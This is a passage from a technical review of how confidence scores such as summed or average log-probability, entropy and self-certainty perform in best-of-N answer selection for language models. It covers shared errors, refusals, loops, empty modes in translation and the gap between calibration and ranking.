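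Newer models also make these errors. Bahuguna describes a study by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. Sixty percent of their errors were on questions where the model's answers were at least 80% consistent across rewordings of the question.

Reasoning before answering seems to make a model's remaining wrong answers more likely to match each other. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used Qwen3 models whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing the weights. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match rose from 0.38 with reasoning off to 0.51 with reasoning on. This chance rose in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark. Reasoning also changes which problems a model gets wrong, so Althoubi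 repeated the comparison on problems that gave errors in both modes. The chance of a match still rose in all nine combinations with enough such problems.

Reasoning also made the model right more often. With reasoning on, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell by a factor of 2.7. This left fewer errors for a vote to overcome, but the remaining errors were harder to outvote.

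### An example with one shared error

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 30% of its samples, gives the same wrong answer in 45%, and in the other 25% gives wrong answers that almost never repeat. Two randomly chosen wrong samples then match about 41% of the time, which is between Althoubi's two figures for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500.

Voting is bound to fail here in the end, because the shared error is the mode. What happens when a system picks the top confidence score depends on how the scores relate to the answers. Suppose that all scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation (SD), and consider three cases. In the first, the scores carry no information. In the second, correct answers score half an SD higher on average than all the wrong ones. In the third, the shared error scores half an SD higher than everything else. The probability of returning the correct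 answer is then:

| Samples | Voting | Top score, no information | Top score, correct answers favoured | Top score, shared error favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 29% | 30% | 47% | 20% |
| 100 | 4% | 30% | 60% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 30% | 68% | 10% |

Choosing the most confident answer can therefore succeed on a question where voting usually fails. If correct answers score half a standard deviation higher in confidence on average, a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one only about 64% of the time. With 100 samples, this modest advantage is still enough to make the most confident answer correct in 60% of cases, compared with 4% for voting.

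Even when the scores favour the shared error, confidence fails more slowly than voting. Write $\delta$ for the error's average advantage in SDs, and measure a score $s$ in SDs above the average correct answer. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with score $s$ is the shared error rather than the correct answer are

$$\frac{0.45}{0.30}\,e^{\delta s-\delta^2/2}$$

The top score among N samples is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, so the odds against the correct answer grow roughly as

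$$e^{\delta\sqrt{2\ln N}}$$

The odds in favor of the error grow without limit as N increases, but more slowly than any power of N. With $\delta=0.5$, the approximation gives odds of about 8.5 to 1 at 1,000 samples (a numerical calculation gives 7.8 to 1) and only about 18 to 1 at a million. Under voting, by contrast, the correct answer's chance of winning shrinks exponentially with N.

This question was chosen to defeat voting, so it doesn't show that confidence is the safer method. A balanced benchmark would have half its questions like this one and half with the rates reversed, to 45% correct answers and a 30% shared error. With 100 samples, voting would get 50% right, because it would win nearly all the reversed questions and lose nearly all the others. Picking the top score would get 67% if correct answers have the half-SD advantage, 37.5% if the scores carry no information, and 20%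 if the shared errors have the advantage. Confidence scores must therefore carry some real information about correctness to make up for discarding the vote.

The example also assumes that an answer can get many different scores, as it does when the model writes out its reasoning. If the model answers directly and always words each answer the same way, summed log-probability gives every copy of an answer the same score. The shared error, with a probability of 0.45, then always outscores the correct answer, with 0.30, so confidence scoring can return the correct answer only when the shared error is missing from the samples. With ten samples, this happens about 0.25% of the time, while voting is right 29% of the time. For short direct answers, confidence scoring therefore converges on the same wrong answer as voting, but with far fewer samples.

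### Whether correct answers outscore the shared error

Kang and colleagues improved accuracy by using self-certainty, which suggests that correct answers score higher often enough to help on average. Measurements on harder questions support this less, at least for scores taken at the final answer.

Bahuguna measured the margin at the answer token, which is the log-probability of the option letter the model chose minus that of the next best option. Even samples that disagreed with the most common answer to their question had a median margin of at least 20.4 nats, or odds of more than 700 million to one. When all the questions were pooled, 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of wrong ones had margins above 10 nats, so the margin was somewhat informative about correctness. Within a question, it was not, as the share of correct samples above 10 nats was 1.4 percentage points lower than the share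 of wrong ones, with a 95% interval from 5.0 points lower to 2.2 points higher. For this one small model, the margin behaves much like the uninformative score in the example. Bahuguna's explanation is that the reasoning has already determined the answer by the time the model writes the letter.

Althoubi used a linear rule to predict correctness from six signals, including the answer token's log-probability. For Qwen3-8B, the weight on that log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on. For Qwen3-32B, it was negative in both modes, but much more so with reasoning on. Althoubi takes the negative weight to mean that confidence at the answer token predicts error. That reading is a bit too strong, because the rule also used agreement among the samples and output length, and a signal can get a negative weight alongside others even if it correlates positively with correctness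 on its own.

A model can also be more confident during reasoning that leads to a wrong answer than during reasoning that leads to a correct one. In *THINKROUTER*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded the highest next-token probability at every step of reasoning for Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, on GPQA Diamond and on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. They called a step low-confidence if that probability fell below a threshold, and tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.95. In most cases, reasoning that ended in a wrong answer had a smaller share of low-confidence steps than reasoning that ended in a correct one. The difference was clearest at thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9.

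This may be because careful reasoning includes steps where the model is less confident. Many of the low-confidence steps were at words such as "but", "alternatively" and "verify", where the model could continue in several ways. A model that makes a familiar error without checking it may write few of these words, and its answer would then score higher when confidence is averaged over the whole output.

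This finding has two limitations. Xu and colleagues pooled the steps from all questions, so the result doesn't establish that wrong answers look more confident than correct answers to the same question. The models also reasoned using a method called Soft Thinking, which feeds the model a weighted blend of likely tokens at each step instead of one sampled token. Xu and colleagues suspect that blending incompatible continuations causes the unfounded confidence. If so, ordinary sampling might not show the same pattern.

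ThinkRouter addresses this by sampling an ordinary token when confidence is low and using Soft Thinking's blend otherwise. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-8B scored 59.0% with ordinary sampling, 62.9% with Soft Thinking and 74.8% with ThinkRouter. Switching between the two modes at random scored 66.0%, so some of the gain over Soft Thinking came from mixing the modes and the rest came from using confidence to decide when to switch.

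## Why short, repetitive and unfinished outputs can score highest

Besides giving complete answers that repeat a shared misconception, models sometimes refuse, stop halfway, repeat a phrase until they hit the length limit, or write nothing. These degenerate outputs are usually rare. Most readers would reject them at a glance, but a confidence score can't screen them out because it depends only on how predictable the tokens were. Different scores favour different kinds of degenerate output.

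### A refusal, a solution and a loop

Suppose a model produces three outputs for a mathematics problem. The first is a five-token refusal. The second is a correct solution of 150 tokens, each with a log-probability of −0.2 (a probability of about 82%). The third starts with 100 tokens at that same log-probability, then one unlikely token at −7 (about 1 in 1,100) starts a loop, and the output repeats itself for 2,000 tokens at −0.005 each (99.5%).

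| Output | Tokens | Summed log-probability | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 5 | **−6.9** | −1.38 |
| Correct solution | 150 | −30 | −0.2 |
| Loop | 2,101 | −37 | **−0.018** |

Choosing by the sum returns the refusal, and choosing by the average returns the loop. The correct solution comes second both times.

The refusal has the higher sum because every token adds a negative number and the solution has thirty times as many tokens. The refusal's tokens are much less predictable (about 25% each, compared with 82%), but the solution would need an average probability of about 95.5% per token to match the refusal's total. In *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution* (2022), choosing by the sum also typically favours shorter programs. This may be why Chen and colleagues found that the sum could do slightly worse than a random choice.

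The sum also favors stopping early. If the correct solution broke off after 50 tokens, its total would be −10 plus the log-probability of the end token at that point. That total is higher than the full solution's −30 as long as the end token's probability there is above $e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion. Almost any halfway point in a long answer could meet that condition.

Dividing by length removes the penalty for long outputs, which was the only thing keeping the loop's score below the solution's. The loop's average exceeds the solution's after 35 repeated tokens. Each further repetition spreads the unlikely step's low log-probability over more tokens, so the average rises towards −0.005.

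The average log-probability favours predictable text, whether long or short. A loop produces a lot of such text, but a one-token "Yes" with a probability of 90% also beats the correct solution, with an average of −0.105.

### Rare outputs and large samples

Degenerate outputs cause errors only when they are sampled, which is more likely in larger batches. The refusal has a probability of about 1 in 1,000, so it appears in 1.6% of batches of 16 samples, 63% of batches of 1,000 and 99.3% of batches of 5,000. If no other output is as probable, the sum selects the refusal whenever it appears. Accuracy on this question therefore can't exceed 98% with 16 samples or 37% with 1,000, however good the other samples are. A developer who tested the rule with 16 samples would probably miss the problem.

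With enough samples from the model's own distribution, the mode (the single most probable output) will turn up, and no output has a higher summed log-probability. Best-of-N selection by that sum therefore tends to the mode as N grows. Zenn and Geiping (2026) also state this in *When are likely answers right?*.

Even when the mode is too rare to be sampled in practice, selection still favours outputs closer to it, and these can be very unusual. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a toy process that produces A with probability 0.8 and B otherwise. Over 100 steps, the most probable sequence is all As, but its probability is only about 2 in 10 billion. An ordinary draw has around 80 As. The best of 1,000 draws by summed log-probability has around 92, and fewer than one draw in a thousand has that many.

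The exact text of the loop, with its total of −37, is too unlikely for anyone ever to sample. But any sufficiently long loop has a better average than the correct solution, so the risk depends on how often the model loops at all. If one sample in 1,000 is a loop of some kind, the chance of getting at least one is again 1.6% with 16 samples and 63% with 1,000.

Sampler settings can change these rates. Top-p sampling at 0.9 would normally exclude a token with a probability of 1 in 1,100, which blocks the unlikely step into this loop. It would also block the refusal if its first word were that improbable. But loops that start without an unlikely step can still get through.

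### Machine translation and the empty string

Machine-translation researchers encountered the problem with highly probable outputs in the 2010s. Their systems used beam search, which extends several partial translations by one token at each step and keeps the ones with the highest summed log-probability. The number it keeps is the beam size. Increasing the beam size usually produces more probable translations, much as increasing N does in best-of-N selection.

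As beams widened, translation quality rose and then fell, which would not have happened if probability tracked quality. The usual measure was BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, shows BLEU for an English–German system peaking at a beam size of 10, after which the translations became too short. Researchers named this decline the beam search curse, and according to *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020), many of them blamed a bias towards short sentences.

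*Multi-Sentence Resampling* (2021) compared translations produced with beam sizes of 5 and 400 and sorted them by type of error. The smallest category, reasonable long translations cut off by the end token, contributed most to the fall in quality with the wider beam. These errors occurred mainly where the narrow beam had produced a long translation. In one dataset, those longer translations averaged 54 tokens, compared with about 25 across the whole test set. This is expected, because finishing a translation lowers its total probability more when more text remains.

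Beam search can miss the most probable translation, so it was unclear what an exact search would find. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) answered this with an exact search method. Each new token lowers a translation's probability, so the search can drop any partial translation once it is less probable than the best complete one found so far. This rules out enough candidates to make finding the most probable translation feasible.

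"On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors: Cat Got Your Tongue?" used exact search to find a model's most probable translation for each of 2,169 English–German sentence pairs. For 51.8% of them, it was the empty string, so the model scored ending immediately above every other option. BLEU, a measure of translation quality, was 30.3 using beam search with a beam size of 10, but 2.1 using exact search. Beam search worked only because it failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences. The empty string was the most probable translation for nearly all source sentences longer than 40 tokens. With a larger and better model, it was still the most probable for 25.8% of all the sentences.

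Banning very short translations didn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many of the winning translations were only slightly longer than the minimum. Dividing each translation's log-probability by its length worked much better. On the sentences where they could run this test, exact search scored 27.2 without this division and 36.4 with it, close to the 37.0 of ordinary beam search.

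This apparent support for average log-probability may not carry over to mathematics problems. The search considered only a limited range of lengths, for example up to 1.2 times the length of the source, which ruled out a 2,000-token loop. A language model solving a mathematics problem usually has a far looser length limit.

Translation models had a failure similar to the loop in the example. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) studied models copying the source sentence instead of translating it. The first copied token was very improbable, but after about three tokens the model became almost certain of each next one. A narrow beam discards the copy at its first token. With a wide beam, the copy stays in the search long enough for its near-certain tokens to make it more probable than the other candidates. BLEU was lower with a beam size of 200 than with 5. In best-of-N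 selection, a large N similarly makes it more likely that an output with an unlikely start and a predictable remainder is sampled, and that output can then score highest.

### A defence of the models

Eikema and Aziz (2020) argued in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that an empty mode doesn't necessarily mean the model is badly broken. MAP decoding means searching for the mode, which is the most probable output. They argued that one can learn little from the mode about a distribution spread over an enormous number of translations, and that researchers should judge a model by its samples.

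In one study, translation models for three language pairs, in both directions, generated 1,000 samples per sentence. The samples matched the lengths of human translations reasonably well, while beam search usually produced shorter translations. On the test sets, the empty string appeared at least once for between 2.8% and 33.3% of sentences, depending on the language pair and direction. For those sentences, it appeared about 1.2 times per 1,000 samples on average. Sampling therefore almost never produced an empty translation, although the empty string was often the models' most probable single output.

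This is a convincing defence of the models, but it makes best-of-N selection by summed log-probability look worse. For at least 41% of the test sentences in every language direction, all 1,000 samples were different, so, as Eikema and Aziz point out, frequency is no reason to prefer the empty string to any of the other 999 outputs. But when the empty string is the mode, selecting by summed log-probability will choose it even if it appears only once among the 1,000 samples.

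### Empty modes in language models

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) show in *MAP's not dead yet* that even a perfectly trained model's most probable output can be degenerate, because probability is spread across many good outputs but is often concentrated on a few bad ones.

Their argument starts with a sentence that has 20 equally good translations. Suppose that a small share $\epsilon$ of the training examples contains, instead of a good translation, one of 10 bad outputs picked at random. A perfect model learns these proportions exactly. Each good translation gets a probability of $(1-\epsilon)/20$ and each bad output gets $\epsilon/10$, so the mode is good as long as $\epsilon$ is below one third. Now replace the sentence with a scientific paper that has $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts. The mode is good only if

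$$\frac{1-\epsilon}{2^{100}}>\frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

which requires $\epsilon$ to be below about $7.9\times10^{-30}$. If one training example in a trillion is bad, the model still writes a good abstract essentially every time, yet its most probable output is junk.

Yoshida and colleagues then adapted the exact search to language models with 7 billion parameters and ran it on 1,000 instructions. For LLaMA-7B, a base model not trained to follow instructions, the mode was empty for 70.7% of them. The figure was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned on examples that always included a full response. Some of the nonempty modes weren't much better. Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 prompts, and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt.

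Most of LLaMA's non-empty modes came from factual questions with a single answer, while Alpaca's and Guanaco's empty modes generally came from open-ended requests. As with abstracts, the more good answers a request has, the less probability each one gets, so an empty output can score highest. This is a problem for confidence scoring, which is most appealing for open-ended tasks.

These are small models from 2023, so their percentages may not hold for current ones. Fine-tuning made empty modes much rarer. But the theoretical argument doesn't depend on a model's size or quality, so there is little reason to think larger models are free of the problem on open-ended prompts.

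Dividing by length doesn't always help either. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a translation model that copies its input with a probability of one in a billion. The copy is about as long as a real translation, so the division changes little. If the text is long enough, the copy will still outscore every good translation.

### How repeated text becomes nearly certain

Repetitive outputs can score highest even when every output has the same length. For *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continue short prompts by exactly 30 tokens, and asked crowdworkers to rate 100 of the results. Ratings rose with summed log-probability up to −58.09, then fell as it increased further. They called this the likelihood trap. Because the length was fixed, summed and average log-probability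 rank the outputs identically, so using the average doesn't avoid the problem.

The most probable continuations were often repetitive. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, a reasonable continuation had a total log-probability of −74, while one that soon went back to copying the prompt had −14.

Less than 0.5% of the model's probability lay beyond the turning point, so an ordinary sample hardly ever landed there. Best-of-N selection would go there much more often. If the share were exactly 0.5%, the chosen output would come from beyond the turning point 8% of the time with 16 samples, 39% with 100 and 99% with 1,000. (The ratings pooled many prompts, so the turning point for any one prompt could be elsewhere.)

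Repetitive text scores well because each repetition makes the next one more probable. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) repeated sentences in a model's context and found that the probability of the next repetition rose almost every time. This happens even when the text is meaningless. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), the probability of strings of random tokens started near zero and approached one after enough repetitions.

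A tiny amount of repetition in the training data may be enough to make a model more confident in repeating itself the longer it does so. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find paths through a graph, using example walks that sometimes returned to the start. When one training example in 1,000 was an endless loop, the probability that a looping model assigned to looping again rose with each round. Without those examples, the probability of returning to the start stayed roughly constant.

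Pipis and colleagues also measured looping in open reasoning models on 60 problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as a loop if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. When the models always took the most probable token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest third of the problems and 13% at the easiest third. Answers ranked by average log-probability are therefore most likely to include loops on the problems where correct answers are scarcest.

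One explanation for loops is that they can start without an unlikely step. Suppose that, in the training examples, the right next step has a probability of 70% and going back to the start has 30%. A model that can't distinguish the right step from four others spreads the 70% evenly across all five, giving each 14%. Going back is then the most probable choice at 30%, even though the right step was more common in the examples. Top-p sampling won't remove it, and a low temperature makes it more likely.

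This makes it hard to choose a temperature, because a low one suppresses rare refusals and other outputs with an improbable start but encourages this kind of loop. A higher temperature largely removed looping in these experiments. However, with 20 responses to each of the 60 problems, a looping rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce only about one loop per model at each temperature, which would look like zero on a plot. At that rate, the candidates in best-of-1,000 selection would include a loop more often than not.

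Models that weren't trained on long reasoning can loop too. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found degenerate text, often with repeated phrases, in four families of open models: GPT-OSS, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama. GPT-OSS and Qwen typically stayed coherent for more than 6,000 characters before degenerating, so a tight length limit would hide this failure.

### Entropy and self-certainty in a loop

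Negative token entropy has much the same weakness as average log-probability. In the loop from the example, the repeated token has a probability of 99.5% at each step. If a single other token has the remaining 0.5%, the entropy of the step is about 0.03 nats. If ordinary steps have an entropy of 0.2 nats, the whole looping output averages about 0.04, far below the correct solution's 0.2, so selecting by negative entropy would also pick the looping output.

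Self-certainty is harder to predict because it depends mostly on the probabilities of unlikely tokens. Take a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a step where the leading token again has 99.5%. If the other tokens share the remaining 0.5% equally, self-certainty is 5.3 nats. If one other token has nearly all of the 0.5% and each of the rest has a probability of $10^{-12}$, self-certainty is 16.1 nats. The leading token has the same log-probability in both cases. Whether a loop scores well on self-certainty therefore depends on the probabilities the model gives to tokens it almost never picks, and can only be determined by measurement.

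### Length and missing answers in practice

Kang and colleagues drew 64 samples per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on fairly hard competition problems, and sorted the samples into correct, incorrect and lacking an answer. Negative perplexity (equivalent to average log-probability) tended to give the samples without an answer higher scores than the others, while self-certainty gave them lower scores.

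Kang and colleagues attribute the missing answers to repetition, early stopping and long chains of reasoning that ignored the instructions. Choosing the sample with the highest average confidence would favor most of these failures. The researchers think the model produces such outputs mainly when a problem is too hard for it, because fewer than 2% of samples lacked an answer on the easiest problems.

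On a more recent set of mathematics problems, every score except self-certainty, including negative entropy, tended to be higher for responses with more characters. Self-certainty hardly changed with length. The other scores' bias is the opposite of the sum's, which favours short responses, and it means that a model could raise its average confidence by writing more.

These results are encouraging for self-certainty, but they come from one model. The formula doesn't guarantee them, because another model could assign different probabilities to its improbable tokens, which could give loops a high score. Both plots also pool all the questions, so they don't show how often an output without an answer would score highest among samples for the same question.

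The accuracy comparison doesn't show this either. Before Kang and colleagues compared the scores as selection rules, they removed every output from which software couldn't extract an answer, mainly because such outputs broke the formatting instructions. This made the comparison with majority voting fairer, but it also removed the outputs that perplexity wrongly favoured. The published accuracy of perplexity is therefore its accuracy when choosing among the outputs that remained.

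The effect of the filter could be large. If 2% of the samples for each question lacked an answer and always outscored the rest, best-of-64 selection without the filter would return no answer on 73% of the questions. The real figure is probably lower, since some samples with complete answers will outscore some of those without.

The same filter is very easy to apply to answers to mathematics problems, but it doesn't catch a response that rambles or repeats itself and still ends in a number. Essays have no final answer to look for, and a program that stops halfway through its task can still look like a program.

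## Calibration, ranking and the effect of preference training

Most of the evidence people cite for trusting a model's confidence concerns calibration across many questions. Best-of-N selection depends instead on how confidence ranks sampled answers to the same question. That ranking can be backwards or uninformative even when calibration over the whole dataset is perfect.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, give a simple case. Suppose a model finds half the questions in a dataset easy and half hard, and every answer to an easy question scores 0.95 while every answer to a hard one scores 0.05:

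| Questions | Share of answers that are correct | Score of every answer | Chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 0.95 | 50% |
| Hard | 5% | 0.05 | 50% |
| Both together | 50% | 0.95 or 0.05 | 95% |

Calibration is perfect, and over the whole dataset a correct answer nearly always scores higher than a wrong one (counting a tie as half a win). But all the answers to the same question have the same score, so picking the top score means picking at random. Accuracy stays at 50% however many samples the model draws, even though 64 samples include at least one correct answer for 98% of questions.

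A model can also be poorly calibrated but rank its answers well. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) describes a hypothetical model whose confidence is 0.9 for every correct answer and 0.8 for every wrong one. Its calibration is terrible, since answers at 0.8 are never right. Yet on the same dataset, choosing the highest-scoring of 64 samples would be right 98% of the time.

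The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$. The useless score above has an ECE of 0, and the perfect selector has an ECE of 0.45.

Taubenfeld and colleagues found a milder version of this mismatch in real models. They drew 30 samples per question from nine models on four reasoning datasets and compared four scores: the average log-probability, the model's rating of its own answer as 0 or 1, its rating on a scale from 0 to 100, and the probability it gave to the rating 1, known as P(True).

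| Score | ECE | Chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one to the same question |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% |
| Average log-probability | 0.090 | 59.0% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% |

The best-calibrated score was the worst at ranking. That isn't very surprising for a rating with two possible values, because at least half of the 30 answers to a question must share one of them. But good calibration doesn't imply bad ranking either: P(True) had the second-best calibration and the best ranking. ECE just isn't much of a guide. (These ECE values come after a standard correction that the researchers fitted to each score.)

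Other comparisons also suggest that calibration is a poor guide to how well a score separates correct answers from wrong ones. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) reports a correlation of only −0.147 across models between expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC, the chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), three confidence signals had statistically indistinguishable ECEs, between 0.036 and 0.043. They differed more in resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. A signal based on behavioural consensus had more than twice the resolution of the model's stated confidence. Both papers pool answers to different questions, so even their AUROC and resolution figures don't show how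 well a score would select among answers to the same question.

### Scores follow difficulty more than correctness

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured the two abilities separately. They tested five reasoning models on GPQA Diamond and two years of the AIME, a high-school mathematics contest. For ranking within a question, they computed the chance that a correct answer outscored a wrong one. For ranking between questions, they computed the chance that, in a pair of questions, the one the model got right more often had the higher average score.

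| Score, averaged over the whole output | Within a question | Between questions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty, from the 20 likeliest tokens | 0.615 | 0.733 |
| Negative entropy, from the 20 likeliest tokens | 0.532 | 0.664 |
| Log-probability of the likeliest token | 0.528 | 0.659 |

The third score is close to the average log-probability, but it uses the most likely token at each step even when the sampler drew another. Ranking between questions was better than ranking within a question in every combination of model, dataset and score. Some of that advantage arises because ranking within a question can only be measured on questions with at least one correct and one wrong answer. When Zhou and colleagues used only those questions for both measures, the advantage shrank, and for self-certainty it was no longer statistically clear.

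The averages also hide large differences between models. For Qwen3-8B, self-certainty ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 67% of the time, while negative entropy did no better than chance. For one small Gemma 4 model, all the scores reached about 66%. For GPT-OSS-20B, none exceeded 53%.

Drawing a second sample and keeping the higher-scoring of the two raises accuracy by $p(1-p)(2q-1)$, where $p$ is the share of correct samples and $q$ is the chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one. On a question that the model gets right half the time, the gain is about 5.8 percentage points with $q=0.615$ and 1.4 points with $q=0.528$.

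An AUROC pooled across questions can make a weak selector look strong. Zhou and colleagues also tested the logit gap, the difference between the logits of the likeliest and twentieth-likeliest tokens. Its AUROC was 0.80 when they pooled all the answers and 0.58 when they compared only answers to the same question. About 99% of the pooled pairs of correct and wrong answers came from different questions, so the pooled figure almost entirely reflected differences in difficulty between questions.

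One problem is that a score averaged over tokens depends on the kind of text. In all five models, digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation scored higher than ordinary words, and the later pieces of a word scored higher than its first piece. A solution with more formulas may therefore score higher without being more likely to be correct. But dropping the later pieces of words didn't reliably fix the ranking.

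The most useful part of an output also depends on what is being judged. The first 1,000 tokens were nearly as good as the whole output for judging which questions the model would get right, but they hardly separated correct answers from wrong ones to the same question. The information for that was mostly near the end. For four of the five models, scoring only the final answer's tokens ranked answers to the same question better than scoring the reasoning or the closing summary, although the average over all five was still only 0.633. Bahuguna found no such signal at the answer token in an older Qwen model on GPQA Diamond, so relying on it in an untested model would be unwise.

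### Zenn and Geiping's four comparisons

In June 2026, Zenn and Geiping published a broad test of summed log-probability. They generated answers with eight decoding methods. Four of these adjust the choice of each next token: low-temperature sampling, top-p sampling, top-k sampling (which keeps the k likeliest tokens) and ε-sampling (which drops tokens below a fixed probability). Two look for the most probable output, namely beam search and best-of-N selection. The last two draw outputs approximately from the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole output to a power $\alpha>1$ and rescales the results to add up to one:

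$$p_\alpha(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid x)^\alpha}$$

This makes probable outputs more common without always returning the single most probable one.

The paper lists 14 models, although it gives the total as 12 in one place. Eight are from the Qwen3 family, four from Qwen2.5 and two from Olmo 3. Half are base models, which have learned only to predict text, and half are post-trained versions. The paper uses up to 500 prompts from each of six datasets: MATH-500, GPQA, HumanEval, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), MedQA (medical questions) and IFEval (a test of following instructions).

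Zenn and Geiping then looked at the correlation between log-probability and correctness at four levels:

| What they compared | Were more probable outputs more often correct? |
|---|---|
| Answers to different prompts in one dataset | Usually |
| Different settings of one decoding method | Not consistently |
| Different decoding methods | Not consistently |
| 32 answers to the same prompt | Not on average, except on MATH-500 |

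At the first level, the correlation was strongest on MATH-500, where it was close to perfect for some models. The clearest exception was IFEval, where base models' more probable answers were less often right. Zenn and Geiping sorted the answers into ten bins by log-probability and correlated the bin averages. This removes most of the scatter between individual answers, so the near-perfect figures somewhat overstate how well log-probability predicts correctness. Rank correlations on the unbinned answers showed the same pattern, but less strongly.

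At the second level, changing a method's settings nearly always changed the log-probability of its outputs, but accuracy moved in the opposite direction about as often as in the same one. At the third level, no method reliably beat low-temperature sampling across the datasets, even when the researchers picked each method's best setting with hindsight. Zenn and Geiping's abstract in the conference listing groups best-of-N selection with beam search as methods that often find more probable but less correct outputs, but the full paper's results are more mixed.

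The fourth level is the one that matters for selection. For each prompt, Zenn and Geiping took 32 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.25 and computed the rank correlation between log-probability and correctness. The correlations were spread symmetrically around zero for both base and post-trained models. With only 32 answers per prompt, even an uninformative score would produce correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.18, so some of the variation between prompts is noise.

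Some of it probably isn't, because the correlation tended to be more positive on prompts where more of the 32 answers were correct, though the overlap was large. This may be because log-probability partly follows how common an answer is. It would then favour correct answers where the model is usually right and wrong ones where the model repeats a mistake, and the two effects would roughly cancel out over a dataset. Zenn and Geiping didn't test this. Whatever the cause, the score seems to work best on questions where more of the answers are already correct and selection is least needed.

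They also tried weighting votes by probability, so that more probable samples counted for more. On the Qwen3 models, this often did worse than plain majority voting. Taubenfeld and colleagues, however, found that weighting votes by response probability improved accuracy over plain voting by about 1% on average. They corrected for length and used held-out questions to tune how strongly the weights should count, which may help explain the difference. Tuning can shrink the influence of a useless score until the method is nearly plain voting, so it has little room to do worse.

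This study provides limited evidence about larger samples. Best-of-N selection stopped at N = 32, the low temperature made the candidates more alike than usual, and the researchers switched off the Qwen3 models' long reasoning because of a 3,072-token length limit. A correlation over all 32 answers also gives little information about the very top of the score distribution, which determines the winner when N is large.

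### What preference training does to calibration

Pretraining rewards calibration in a base model, because it penalizes the model by the negative log-probability of the text that comes next. Suppose that, on some kind of question, a model gives its top answer a probability of 70%, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the average penalty by about 0.02 nats per question. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining should pick up easy gains like this, as long as the model can predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing.

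Preference training rewards the outputs that people or other models prefer, regardless of whether the model's probabilities match how often it is right.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues reported that pretrained models were well calibrated. According to Plaut and colleagues, Kadavath's team also briefly examined one fine-tuned model, which was quite miscalibrated. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 then became the usual reference for this problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when they improve accuracy.

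Plaut and colleagues tested 14 chat models from that period on multiple-choice questions. Nearly all were overconfident, and the more accurate models were not better calibrated. But the probability of the chosen option still helped predict whether it was correct, and did so better in more accurate models. AUROC rose from 52% for Falcon 7B, the least accurate model, to 86% for GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate. Each model gave one answer per question, so this is again evidence about whether confidence separates the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong.

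Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison with newer models. They took the base version and the instruct version (the one trained as a chat assistant) of six open models, and read off the probabilities of the four options on MMLU questions:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruct | ECE, base | ECE, instruct |
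|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
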